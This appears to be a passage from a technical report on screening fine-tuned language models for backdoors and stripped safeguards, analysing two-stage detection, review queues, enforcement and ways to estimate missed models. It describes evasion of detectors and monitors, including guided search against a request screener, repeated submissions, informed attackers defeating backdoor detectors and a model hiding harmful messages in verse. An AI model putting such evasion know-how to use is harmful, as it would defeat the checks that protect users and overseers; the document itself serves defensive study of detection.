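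$$\text{hits} = \pi N d_1 d_2 \qquad \text{false alarms} = (1-\pi) N f_1 f_2$$

| Screen | Hits | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diff score alone | 8.5 | 219 | 3.7% |
| Diff score, then an audit at 56.2% and 1% | 4.8 | 2.2 | 69% |
| Diff score, then an audit at 60.1% and 5% | 5.1 | 10.9 | 32% |

With the stricter audit, the human reviewer has seven cases to check instead of 227, and most of those are harmful models. But the agent wrongly clears 3.7 of the 8.5 harmful models it receives, so the whole screen finds fewer than half of the ten harmful models.

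These figures combine rates from two unrelated experiments. Bulut tested one backdoor in a small model, and Egler and colleagues tested eight attacks on OpenAI's GPT models. Nobody has run one method after the other on the same fine-tunes.

The ratio $d/f$ is 39 for the diff score and 56 for the stricter audit. Multiplying the starting odds of 1 to 999 by both ratios gives odds of about 2.2 to 1 that a model flagged at both stages is harmful. *Agentic Security* (2026), a review of AI tools for penetration testing, gives an example in which 5% of findings are real. A first check with a 90% detection rate and a 30% false-positive rate has a precision of 14%, and a second with rates of 85% and 10% raises it to 57%.

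### When both stages make the same mistake

Multiplying the two stages' rates is correct only if the agent is as accurate on flagged models as on models in general, which is doubtful for benign models. A fine-tune whose safeguards weakened during harmless training may have an unusual diff and also give the agent a harmful answer, so that both stages flag it.

Bulut's results show how strongly the errors of two stages can be correlated. The language-model reviewer wrongly flagged 12 of 960 clean models, including some trained on the same words as the backdoor. A scripted rule applied to the same pages wrongly flagged 61. If their errors were independent, the rule would have repeated about one of the reviewer's 12 false alarms, but it repeated eight. Used as a second stage, the rule would cut the 219 false alarms in the batch to about 146, rather than the 14 expected if the errors were independent.

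The next example keeps the overall false positive rates at about 2.19% for the diff score and 1% for the agent. Suppose that 100 of the 9,990 benign models are odd in a way that looks dangerous. The diff score flags 40% of these and 1.8% of the rest, and the agent flags 50% of the odd ones and 0.5% of the rest.

| Benign models | Number | Flagged by the diff score | Flagged by both |
|---|---|---|---|
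| Odd | 100 | 40 | 20 |
| Ordinary | 9,890 | 179 | 0.9 |
| All | 9,990 | 219 | 21 |

False alarms rise from 2.2 to 21. If hits stay at 4.8, precision falls from 69% to 19%, although neither detector got worse by its own published measure.

Correlation between the stages affects hits much less than false alarms. With hit rates of 85.1% and 56.2%, the two stages together find between 4.1 and 5.6 of the ten harmful models on average, whatever the correlation. The number of false alarms can be anywhere from zero to 100.

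If both stages miss the same harmful models, the average number of hits rises slightly, because the diff score drops only models the agent would have cleared anyway. But an attacker who uses a subtle backdoor will get past both stages almost every time. For example, Messenger's two activation checks both let the uncensored model DarkIdol through.

Running the same detector twice helps only if its errors are random. When Bulut had the reviewer read 31 pages again, it gave the same verdict every time. Kisielewicz, Kędziora and Nguyen (2026), in *Escalate or Close*, found both random and consistent errors in models that screen web requests and escalate suspicious ones to a slower examination. They edited attacks repeatedly, guided by the probability that one model, Jev, returned, and got 43% past it. When they resubmitted the successful requests, Jev escalated them in 60% of its answers. Another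 model, Clef, always repeated its first answer.

A second stage works better when it uses different evidence from the first. *Agentic Security* recommends using a model from another provider, another kind of evidence, or a fixed rule, and warns that two prompts to the same model amount to one detector. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe a system that Anthropic built to stop its models from helping with weapons of mass destruction. A small classifier that reads the model's internal activations and a separate one that reads the conversation worked better together than either did alone. A weight comparison followed by a behavioural test combines different evidence in a similar way, although both can still flag a fine-tune that is merely unusual.

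### Requiring agreement or accepting either flag

Two detectors can also both examine every model, with the screener flagging a model either only when both detectors flag it or when at least one does. If the detectors' errors are independent, requiring both flags gives a detection rate of $d_1 d_2$ and a false positive rate of $f_1 f_2$, as before. Requiring only one flag gives a detection rate of $1-(1-d_1)(1-d_2)$ and a false positive rate of $1-(1-f_1)(1-f_2)$.

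Bulut's reviewer read two kinds of page about the same 47 backdoored models, one computed from the weights and one from the models' outputs. It flagged seven models only from the output pages and one only from the weight pages. The next table applies these results to the batch of 10,000.

| Rule | Backdoored models flagged | Hits in the batch | False alarms if errors are independent | Possible range |
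|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight page alone | 40 of 47 | 8.5 | 219 | – |
| Output comparison alone | 46 of 47 | 9.8 | 62 | – |
| Both must flag | 39 of 47 | 8.3 | 1.4 | 0–62 |
| Either may flag | 47 of 47 | 10 | 280 | 219–281 |

Requiring both the outputs and the weights to raise an alarm gives a precision of 86% if their errors are independent. If every false alarm from the outputs is also a false alarm from the weights, precision falls to 12%, slightly worse than the output comparison alone. The output comparison produced only one false alarm, which is too few to show how often the two coincide.

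Flagging a model when either detector flags it is useful if the detectors miss different harmful models. Lelle's behavioural score missed six poisoned adapters when none of the test phrases resembled the trigger, but the weight score caught all six. The two scores were still fairly closely correlated (rank correlation 0.74). Flagging an adapter if either score was too high caught all 30 poisoned adapters and flagged none of the four clean ones.

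A hub could likewise add a short behavioural test to the diff score. Messenger's test of 20 harmful requests takes two to three minutes per model and exposes DarkIdol immediately. Testing all 10,000 fine-tunes would take 333 to 500 hours on one graphics processor, or about two days on ten. Running the full auditing agent on every model would cost $10,000 even at $1 per audit.

The cheapest rule depends on how common the problem is. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) compared rules for catching errors in a customer-service system, where a missed error cost $50 and a false alarm $0.42. Using one good detector alone was cheapest when errors made up 0.5% to 10% of cases. Requiring a second, noisier detector to agree lowered the highest possible detection rate from 99% to 94%. Acting on a flag from either detector became cheapest at an error rate of 20%.

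A screener can act on a single flag for some decisions and require agreement for others. *HydroJEV* (2026), a study of attacks and faults in water networks, treats dismissing a real attack as the most serious mistake. In one of its designs, a fast model's verdict of "harmless" is accepted only if another judge agrees. Otherwise, a larger language model reviews the case. For fine-tuned models, either flag could be enough to start an audit, while removing a model would require two kinds of evidence to agree.

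### Choosing both thresholds under a budget

Later stages examine only the models that the diff score flags, so they cannot catch a harmful model that the score misses. Flagging a benign model only leads to an unnecessary audit. This is a reason to set the diff score's threshold low and leave most of the sorting to the agent.

The next table shows the batch screened at the invented thresholds of 70, 50 and 30 from earlier sections, then audited with one of the two pairs of rates above. The calculations assume that errors are independent.

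| Diff-score threshold | Audits | Audit false positive rate | Hits | False alarms | Cases for reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 227 | 1% | 2.8 | 2.2 | 5 |
| 70 | 227 | 5% | 3.0 | 11 | 14 |
| 50 | 1,007 | 1% | 4.5 | 10 | 14 |
| 50 | 1,007 | 5% | 4.8 | 50 | 55 |
| 30 | 3,007 | 1% | 5.6 | 30 | 36 |
| 30 | 3,007 | 5% | 6.0 | 150 | 156 |

Suppose reviewers can handle 14 cases per batch. Combining a lenient diff score with a strict audit finds 4.5 harmful models, compared with 3.0 for a strict diff score and a lenient audit, but it requires 780 more audits.

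How far to lower the diff score's threshold depends on the price of an audit. An extra benign model costs an audit, $C_{\text{test}}$, plus a small chance of a wrongful refusal. An extra harmful model is worth catching only if the audit catches it too. Lowering the threshold is therefore worthwhile if

$$\frac{\Delta d_1}{\Delta f_1} > \frac{1-\pi}{\pi} \times \frac{C_{\text{test}} + f_2\, C_{\text{refusal}}}{d_2\, C_{\text{miss}}}$$

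At the invented prices used earlier, $10 for a test and $1,000 for a wrongful refusal, each extra benign model flagged costs $20 on average with the audit and $1,000 without it. Lowering the threshold from 70 to 50 saves money if a miss costs more than about $9,200 with the audit, or $259,000 without it.

These calculations assume the audit's rates stay fixed as more models arrive, which is unlikely. *Is Escalation Worth It?* (2026), which analyses chains of language models, notes that a threshold also changes how difficult the escalated cases are. Among models with low diff scores, the agent may find harmful ones harder to catch and benign ones easier to clear.

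Web security provides direct evidence that a looser first stage finds more. When Kisielewicz and colleagues let Jev escalate 5% of harmless requests, it escalated at least 97.6% of every family of attacks. At 0.1%, it escalated 82% to 97%, depending on the family. A detector trained on examples did much worse on unfamiliar attacks. With the same 5% limit, it escalated only 50% to 81% of one attack family over ten training runs when the researchers left that family out of its training, but nearly all of it when they included it. The detector also gave high-confidence harmless ratings to many of the attacks it missed, so escalating only uncertain cases would not have recovered them.

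Loosening the first stage's threshold adds little compute when the second stage accounts for a small share of the total. In an early version of Anthropic's system, the second classifier used about three times as much compute per conversation as the first but examined only about 10% of the traffic. The first classifier accounted for 77% of the total compute, and doubling the share of traffic escalated would have added less than a quarter to that total. Cunningham and colleagues could let the first classifier flag so much because a flag led to another check rather than a refusal. Their final system flagged only 0.05% of production traffic.

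In the running example, the diff score escalates one model in 44, so audits take more time in total than the first stage if an audit takes more than 44 times as long as a diff score. This is probably usual, since even Bulut's reviewer typically read a page in 12 seconds, whereas an audit takes minutes.

A screener can stay within an audit budget by setting the threshold from past uploads, as described earlier, but with a safety margin. *Calibrate-Then-Delegate* (Pona, Kazemi and colleagues, 2026) does this for a monitor that checks prompts, using held-out data to guarantee with 90% confidence that the share escalated stays within budget. At the same confidence level, a screener with 1,000 past uploads and a budget for auditing 3% of new ones could use a threshold that flags at most 22 of the 1,000.

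Pona and colleagues also escalate the cases where a second opinion is likely to improve the verdict, rather than those where the first detector is least certain. With a budget of 35%, this raised accuracy by 2.8 percentage points. The result suggests giving the agent the fine-tunes for which it has something to test, such as a suspected trigger word.

Some systems skip the second stage when a score is extreme. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes a monitor that sends a case to a language model only when its score falls between two thresholds. Screeners of fine-tuned models can likewise pass models with low scores, but they should be cautious about acting on high scores. When harmful models are rare, even a score of 93 from Bulut's reviewer may mean only an 8% chance of a backdoor (see the section on costs).

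### The review queue

Alerts that survive the audit wait for a person. Suppose that alerts arrive at random at an average rate of $\lambda$ a day and that reviewers can finish $\mu$ a day. In the simplest model of a queue, with one line and review times that vary at random, the mean time from alert to decision is

$$W = \frac{1}{\mu - \lambda}$$

If a team can review eight alerts a day and receives seven, a decision takes one day on average. If it receives 7.9, a decision takes ten days, and the average number of open cases, $\lambda W$, grows from seven to 79. Keeping reviewers busy 99% of the time therefore makes decisions slow, and if alerts arrive faster than the team can review them, the backlog grows without limit.

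If the batch of 10,000 arrives over 50 days and people review every diff-score alert without an audit, they get 4.5 alerts a day. If they can review five a day, a decision takes about two days. But the false positive rate is uncertain, and at the top of its 95% interval they would get nine alerts a day and have about 200 cases waiting after 50 days. A service should plan its capacity for the upper end of the interval, or have a rule for raising the threshold when the queue gets too long.

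Alerts also arrive in bursts, for instance after the release of a popular base model, so delays will probably be longer than the formula predicts. Attackers can cause bursts too. Kisielewicz and colleagues padded harmless web requests with meaningless parameters, and Clef escalated 97% of them, enough to overload the slower stage. An uploader could try the same with strange but harmless fine-tunes. Grouping near-identical models into one case and limiting how many cases each account can have in the main queue would reduce the damage.

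The other risk is *alert fatigue*, in which people who see mostly false alarms stop looking carefully. Security teams have long faced this risk. Kisielewicz and colleagues describe junior analysts working through a stream of alerts, many of them false, and passing on the ones they can't rule out. This is evidence about workload, but it doesn't measure how many real attacks tired analysts miss. Nobody seems to have measured this for reviewers of fine-tunes either.

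Without an audit stage, reviewers receive 227 alerts, 8.5 of them for harmful models. With one, they receive seven alerts, 4.8 of them for harmful models. Reviewers find more harmful models with the audit only if fatigue reduces the share they recognise in the long queue to less than 56% of the share they recognise in the short one. Fatigue could have that effect when 26 of every 27 alerts are false, as they are without the audit. If fatigue is milder, the audit's benefit is the labour it saves.

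### Which case to review first

Reviewing cases in order of expected harm is better than reviewing them in order of arrival, which ignores how much each one matters. Expected harm is the probability that the model is harmful multiplied by the harm it would do before reviewers reach a decision. A model with an 8% chance of a backdoor and 50,000 users puts 4,000 users at risk on average, while one with an 80% chance and 200 users puts 160 at risk, so the less suspicious model should be reviewed first. For uncensored models, capability is a better guide to harm than the number of users.

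If reviews differ greatly in length, the screener should divide this product by the expected review time, so that a quick case can go ahead of a slow one of equal importance. The cases that look most harmless might then wait forever, which is unfair to customers whose models are on hold. Reviewers can prevent this by reserving part of each day for the oldest cases.

The probabilities need checking because the two stages' errors may be correlated. Multiplying the stages' ratios would give every model that both stages flag a 69% probability of being harmful, when the true figure could be 19%. After a few hundred decisions, the screener can correct the estimates by comparing them with the share of reviewed models that turned out to be harmful.

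### What the reviewer should see

A reviewer can do little with only a score. Bulut's language model returns up to three findings, each giving the old text, the new text, where the change occurs, which rows of the page support it, and whether the customer's brief allows it. For all 40 backdoored models that it flagged, the first finding described the change correctly.

Findings for benign models can look as well supported as findings for harmful ones. All 12 of the automated reviewer's false alarms cited real rows of the page, and Bulut did not test whether people could tell the two kinds of finding apart. A person who only reads the explanation may repeat the machine's mistake. The human reviewer should also see evidence that doesn't come from the same page, such as whether the fine-tuned model gives the suspicious word a higher probability than the base model does, given the same task.

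Egler and colleagues' agent writes a report with its main findings, a summary of the evidence and a risk score. For the model that hides messages in verse, one report gave the rate of harmful answers as 34.67% with the system prompt from the training data and 14.33% with an ordinary one. The report also described how the code works. A reviewer could repeat the test with the exact prompts and both models' answers.

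The file should also include evidence that the model is harmless, such as the stated purpose of the fine-tune, clean reference models with similar scores, and tests that found nothing. The report should list any suspected triggers the agent tried without success.

### From a warning label to removal

Short of removing a model, a hub can attach a warning, hide the model from search results, or hold it until a reviewer decides. A fine-tuning service can delay deployment or let the model run only under close monitoring. Milder actions do less damage to an innocent maker, so they need less evidence.

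Suppose an action costs the maker of a harmless model $c$ and prevents a share $s$ of the harm $H$ from a harmful one. If a model has probability $p$ of being harmful, the action's expected benefit is $p\,s\,H - (1-p)\,c$. The table uses invented costs, with $H$ set at $10,000.

| Action | Cost if the model is benign | Share of harm prevented | Best choice when the chance of harm is |
|---|---|---|---|
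| None | $0 | 0% | Below 1% |
| Warning label | $20 | 20% | 1% to 2.6% |
| Hold for review | $100 | 50% | 2.6% to 18% |
| Removal | $1,000 | 90% | Above 18% |

A diff-score alert has a 3.7% chance of being correct, which on these figures justifies holding the model but not removing it. A model that also fails the audit has a 69% chance of being harmful if errors are independent, well above the limit for removal. With the correlated errors in the earlier example, the chance is 19%, barely above the limit. If a harmful model did ten times as much damage, removal would be the best choice whenever the chance of harm was above 2.2%, and the hub could remove models based on the diff score alone.

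A model that the audit clears still has about a 1.7% chance of being harmful, 17 times the average for the batch, because the agent misses so many harmful models. The table would give it a warning label, but 58 of every 59 such labels would be wrong, and users would soon learn to ignore them. A private note and a second test if the model becomes popular would probably work better.

Labels are also useless if nearly every model gets one. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (Tanveer, 2026) tested a scanner on five backdoored and 17 clean models. The scanner rated four of the backdoored models "backdoored", and the fifth and all 17 clean ones "suspicious". The "suspicious" rating therefore gives a hub no reason to treat any model differently. The "backdoored" rating raised no false alarms in this small test, so it could justify a hold.

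A warning also doesn't protect users who ignore it. *Malicious ML Model Report* (Ali, May 2026) describes a Hugging Face repository whose adapter files ran hidden commands and read sensitive files when a user opened them. The repository was flagged "unsafe", but anyone could still download it. The threat was malicious code rather than the model's behaviour, but a backdoored model with a warning label would pose the same problem.

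The maker needs a way to appeal any action beyond a private note. The service should tell the maker what behaviour the reviewers found and let them explain it, for instance by showing that a client had asked for the new web address. Someone other than the original reviewer should decide the appeal using new tests, since rerunning a detector on the same evidence will probably give the same result. The service should not reveal the diff score, because an attacker could use it to adjust a model until it passes, as the guided search against Jev did with web requests. Appeals also take up review time, so a service that refuses all 227 flagged models may do fewer audits but then have to review many of the same cases as complaints.

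## Estimating how many harmful models are missed

When reviewers investigate all 227 alerts in the running example, they learn the screen's precision, which is the share of alerts that are correct. They can't calculate its detection rate from the alerts alone, because any harmful models it missed are among the 9,773 that passed, which nobody examined. If reviewers confirm eight harmful models, the batch may have contained nine or 80.

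Medical researchers call this problem *verification bias*. Doctors usually recommend a biopsy only to men whose blood test result for prostate cancer is above a certain level, so they rarely find cancers in men with normal results. One trial of nearly 19,000 men offered every participant a biopsy after seven years. In the placebo group, more than half of the men found to have cancer had tested normal throughout, according to *Getting It Right*, an article on clinical trials.

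Content moderators have the same difficulty. Facebook (2021) reported that, of the hate speech it removed, its systems had found over 97% before any user complained, but acknowledged that this figure doesn't show what the company is missing. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, measured such a gap by running a simple keyword filter on 1.7 million comments that people had already labelled. The filter caught only a third of the toxic comments, even though 58% of the comments it removed were toxic and it classified nearly 95% of all comments correctly. Checking only the removed comments would have revealed the 58% figure but not how many toxic comments the filter had missed.

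### What a random audit can show

The obvious remedy is to examine some of the models that passed. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, explain the correction with an invented group of 500 patients. A scan looks abnormal in 100 of them, 75 of those have a biopsy, and 50 have cancer. Of the 400 with normal scans, 40 have a biopsy, and five have cancer. Among patients who had a biopsy, the scan detected 50 of 55 cancers, or 91%. But if the biopsied patients are typical of their groups, there are about 67 cancers among the 100 patients with abnormal scans and 50 among the 400 with normal scans. The corrected detection rate is 67 out of 117, or 57%.

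For a hub that investigates every alert and audits $n$ of the $N_{\text{pass}}$ models that passed, the same estimate is

$$\text{detection rate} \approx \frac{H}{H + N_{\text{pass}}\, x / n}$$

where $H$ is the number of harmful models among the alerts and $x$ the number found by the audit. The trouble is that $x$ is tiny. In the medical example, finding two cancers instead of five among the 40 patients raises the corrected rate to 77%, finding one raises it to 87%, and finding none raises it to 100%.

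The hub's estimate is even less stable, and no possible audit result brings it close to the true detection rate of 85%. About 1.5 harmful models are among the 9,773 that passed, so an audit of 300 has more than a 95% chance of finding none, and the formula then gives a detection rate of 100%. If the audit finds one, the formula counts it as about 33 missed models, and the estimate drops to 21%.

An interval shows the uncertainty better than the estimate alone. If an audit of 300 passed models finds no harmful ones, then by the rule of three, up to about 1% of all passed models could still be harmful, which is nearly 100 models. The detection rate could then be as low as 8%.

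Combining audits over a year helps only a little. At 200 uploads a day, a hub that audits 300 passed models per batch completes about 2,200 audits in a year. There is a 72% chance that it still finds no harmful models. If so, it could conclude that the detection rate is at least 39%, provided that neither the uploads nor the screen changed during the year.

Marchant and Rubinstein (2020), in *Needle in a Haystack*, show why plain random sampling does so badly. To estimate a detection rate $d$ with standard error $w$ at prevalence $\pi$, somebody has to label about

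$$\frac{d(1-d)}{w^2\,\pi}$$

randomly chosen cases, because only a share $\pi$ of the labels concern harmful ones. An interval of about ten points either side of 85% would take some 51,000 fine-tunes, or five whole batches.

Lawyers face this problem when they must show that a search of company files found most of the relevant documents. They sometimes use a test that takes less work, in which they sample the discarded documents and accept the search if none of the sample is relevant. Dimm calculates in *Confirming Recall Adequacy With Unbiased Multi-Stage Acceptance Testing* that showing a detection rate of at least 70% this way takes about $12/\pi$ documents. For the hub that is 12,000 models, more than the batch contains. By Dimm's formula, even a screen with a true detection rate of 85% would fail the test about 84% of the time, because one missed model in the sample is enough to fail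 it.

### Mistakes in the audit itself

These calculations assume that audits are always correct. If the hub uses an auditing agent with the rates that Egler and colleagues measured (56.2% detection at a 1% false positive rate), the 300 audits produce three false alarms on average and have less than a 3% chance of detecting a harmful model. A hub that counted those three false alarms as harmful models would conclude that it had missed about 98.

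Pinterest, the image-sharing site, deals with the same problem when it estimates how often users see content that breaks its rules. A language model labels a daily sample. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, point out that if 0.1% of the content breaks a rule and the labeller wrongly flags just 0.1% of the rest, about half of its finds are false. They give a standard correction:

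$$\text{true share} = \frac{\text{measured share} - f}{d - f}$$

Here $d$ and $f$ are the labeller's detection and false positive rates. If $f$ is 1%, the corrected share is zero with three alarms in 300 audits and negative with two, a sign that the sample is too small for the correction to be much use. The hub would do better to have a person check every model the agent flags in the sample, since there will be only a few.

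Having a person review the agent's alarms doesn't correct its misses. The agent would miss 44% of any harmful models in the sample, so even if reviewers dismiss every alarm, the 300 audits are consistent with about 170 harmful models among those that passed. If the agent missed none, that figure would be nearly 100. The true number could be higher than 170 if the harmful models that pass the diff score screen are also the hardest for the agent to detect.

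### Using the diff score to choose what to audit

If harmful models tend to score higher than benign ones, harmful models that pass screening should often score just below the threshold, so an audit is most likely to find them there. But auditing only models just below the threshold provides no evidence about models with low scores.

A compromise is to give every model that passed the screen some chance of selection, with a higher chance for those with higher scores. If model $j$ has a chance $q_j$ of selection and turns out to be harmful, it counts as $1/q_j$ models, so a harmful model with a 10% chance counts as ten. The sum of these counts estimates how many harmful models the screen missed. This weighting removes the bias towards high scores, as long as no model's chance is zero.

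The table compares three ways of allocating 300 audits, using the invented scores from earlier sections, with 10 harmful models among 10,000 and a threshold of 50. Two harmful models and 8,991 benign ones pass. The two harmful models score between 30 and 50, as do 1,998 of the benign ones. The last column gives 95% limits and assumes that every audit is correct.

| Models audited | Chance of finding at least one of the two | Harmful models that could remain if the audit finds none |
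|---|---|---|
| 300 at random from all that passed | 6.6% | 88 |
| 300 with scores from 30 to 50 | 28% | No limit for scores below 30 |
| 200 with scores from 30 to 50, 100 with lower scores | 19% | 205 |

The mixed sample is about three times as likely as the random one to find a missed model, but if it finds none, that is weaker evidence that few were missed, because only 100 audits cover the 6,993 models with low scores. A hub should favour high-scoring models if it mainly wants to catch harmful ones, and sample more randomly if it wants to put an upper limit on how many it could be missing.

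For the same number of labels, Dobi and colleagues found 6 to 11 times as many violations when they weighted the sample by a risk score as when they weighted it only by how often people saw the content. In a simulation, weighting by the score narrowed the interval by about 46%. Weighting by the fourth power of the score made the interval 2.9 times as wide as ordinary score weighting did, because a violation with a low score then had a very large weight in the estimate. Wei and colleagues divided comments into groups by score and sampled from each group, which cut the number of labels needed by up to half. A poor score made this method less efficient but did not bias its estimates.

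However, a detector's score can't help an audit find the harmful models that the detector rates as harmless. In Bulut's test of the weight page, all the missed models scored 20 or less, so an audit of models scoring just below the threshold of 50 would have found none of them. Another detector's score would be a better guide. For example, Bulut's comparison of outputs flagged all seven backdoored models that the weight page missed.

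### Planting harmful test models

A hub that needs 100 harmful models to measure its detection rate would have to wait for about 100,000 uploads, and would then have to find them all. It can instead make 100 itself, add them to the stream, and count how many the screen flags. The number of these *seeded* models determines how precise the result is:

| Seeded models flagged | 95% interval for the detection rate |
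|---|---|
| 17 of 20 | 62% to 97% |
| 85 of 100 | 76% to 91% |
| 340 of 400 | 81% to 88% |

Twenty seeded harmful models are enough to reveal a broken screen, and 100 give a usable estimate of the miss rate. Going from 100 to 400 only halves the width of the interval around that estimate. Fine-tunes in the study by Egler and colleagues cost $120 each on average. At that price, 100 seeded models would cost $12,000, though small open models should be much cheaper.

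If the hub only wants to know whether its detection rate is acceptable, it can often stop early. Dimm designed a multi-stage test for a required rate of about 75%. It begins with 25 known cases. The search passes if it found at least 24 of them and fails if it found 14 or fewer. Otherwise, the sample is enlarged, up to 400 cases. The limits at each stage keep the chance of a wrong verdict below 2.5% if the true rate is under 70% or over 80%. If the true rate is 85%, the test needs 87 cases on average.

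Seeded models can also test the later stages. If the agent and the reviewers don't know which models are seeded, the hub can count how many the agent clears and how many the reviewers dismiss, including on days with a long queue. Most seeded models need only go through the diff score, since sending all 100 to the reviewers at once would add about 85 alerts to the usual 227. The hub must also block downloads of seeded models and leave these models out when it calculates precision.

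The measured rate applies only to attacks like those in the seeded set, and the people who build that set know only the attacks somebody has already described. Bulut's reviewer flagged 85.1% of models with the familiar redirect and none of the 12 with one changed character in a host name. A seeded set split evenly between the two would give a detection rate of about 43%, and other mixes would give anything from zero to 85%. The hub should therefore report a separate rate for each kind of attack. It could also ask people who haven't seen the detector to design some of the seeded models, so that the set doesn't just repeat the examples used to build the detector.

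### Later reports of harm

Users sometimes discover that a model that passed the screen is harmful. Each confirmed report is a known miss, so these reports set an upper limit on the detection rate. If reviewers found 8.5 harmful models in a batch and users later report three more, the screen caught at most 74% of the harmful models in that batch. Random audits usually find nothing, and they set a lower limit on that rate.

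The upper limit is loose because most harm probably goes unreported. Dobi and colleagues note that some users don't report content they were looking for, and this surely applies to people who download an uncensored model. At Pinterest, the amount of rule-breaking content that users saw correlated only weakly with confirmed reports. Reports also arrive late, especially for a backdoor that stays inactive until a certain date. A month without reports is therefore weak evidence that the screen works, and the count for any batch can keep rising for years.

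Reports are still useful because they can reveal kinds of attack that nobody thought to seed. When a report reveals a new attack, the hub can examine similar models that passed screening and add the attack to its seeded set.

### Submitters who try to pass

The detection rate can fall if the people who submit harmful models know how the screen works, but the discussion so far has treated it as fixed. Khilar, and separately Petrowitsch and colleagues, reported that informed attackers could defeat every detector they tested. In Khilar's experiments, the most effective attacks did not weaken the backdoor.

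A detection rate measured on ordinary harmful models therefore overestimates how often the detector catches informed attackers. Suppose that five of the ten harmful models in the batch come from people who know how to evade the detector. The detection rate falls from 85% to about 43%, but the number of alerts falls only from 227 to 223, which is too small a change to notice. Seeded models wouldn't reveal the drop in detection either, unless their makers knew as much as the attackers. To create such models, a service can hire a team, tell it how the detector works, and record how many attempts it needs to get a harmful model through.

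The number of attempts matters even for attackers who know nothing about the detector. If the screen catches each submission with probability $d$, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of $k$ submissions passes is

$$1 - d^{\,k}$$

If a screen detects 85% of harmful models, the chance that at least one of an attacker's harmful submissions passes is 15% for one submission, 28% for two, 56% for five and 80% for ten. To keep that chance at 15% for five submissions, the screen would have to catch 97% of harmful models. Adding an audit raises the chance if a model can pass by satisfying either stage. Under that rule, the diff score and the stricter audit together catch about 48% of harmful models, so the chance that at least one of five submissions passes is 97.5%.

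Real attempts aren't fully independent. Somebody who uploads the same file again will usually get the same score, and a detector that always recognises a certain kind of backdoor will catch it however often the attacker retrains the model. But an attacker who switches to other kinds of backdoor may need fewer attempts than the formula predicts to find one that the detector never recognises.

### Making repeated attempts harder

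Each failed attempt to get a harmful model past screening leaves the hub with a flagged model. If the hub closes the account after confirming the first harmful model, the attacker gets only one try, with a 15% chance of success. The hub can also re-examine every model from that account that passed earlier.

An unconfirmed flag is a poor reason to close an account. At a false positive rate of 2.19%, a customer who submits 20 harmless models has a 36% chance of at least one flag. Requiring two flags among five submissions before closing an account would affect about 0.5% of harmless customers if false alarms were independent. But one customer's models often share a recipe, so a customer with one false alarm is more likely to have another.

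None of this stops an attacker who opens a new account for each attempt. A fine-tuning service can link accounts through payment details, which a free hub may not have. The hub can still compare uploads, since repeated versions of one attack may have similar weights or training settings.

Using detectors that work differently makes each attempt at evasion less likely to succeed. Petrowitsch and colleagues found that no single method resisted both kinds of evasion they tried, but the kind that defeated one group of methods left another group largely unaffected. If two detectors each catch 85% of harmful models independently and either can raise a flag, an attacker with five tries has an 11% chance of getting a harmful model through, instead of 56% with one detector. False alarms in the batch rise from 219 to about 433 if each detector has the false positive rate of the running example. Attackers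 who know about both detectors will try to evade both, so the real benefit is probably smaller.

The hub can also send a random share of passed models to the second stage, so that even attackers who have learned to get a low diff score may be audited. If the hub audits 10% of passed models and the agent catches 56.2% of the harmful ones it audits, a harmful model that always passes the diff score still has a 5.6% chance of being detected. That gives little protection against a single upload, but someone who submits 20 such models has a 69% chance of being caught at least once. The agent may do worse against informed attackers, and Egler and colleagues conclude that attackers can still often evade it.

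In the running example, this adds about 977 audits and ten false alarms per batch. The extra work is easier to justify because the same audits also serve as the random sample for estimating misses. If all 977 audits in a batch were correct and found no harmful models, at most about 29 harmful models could remain among those that passed, compared with nearly 100 if only 300 models were audited.
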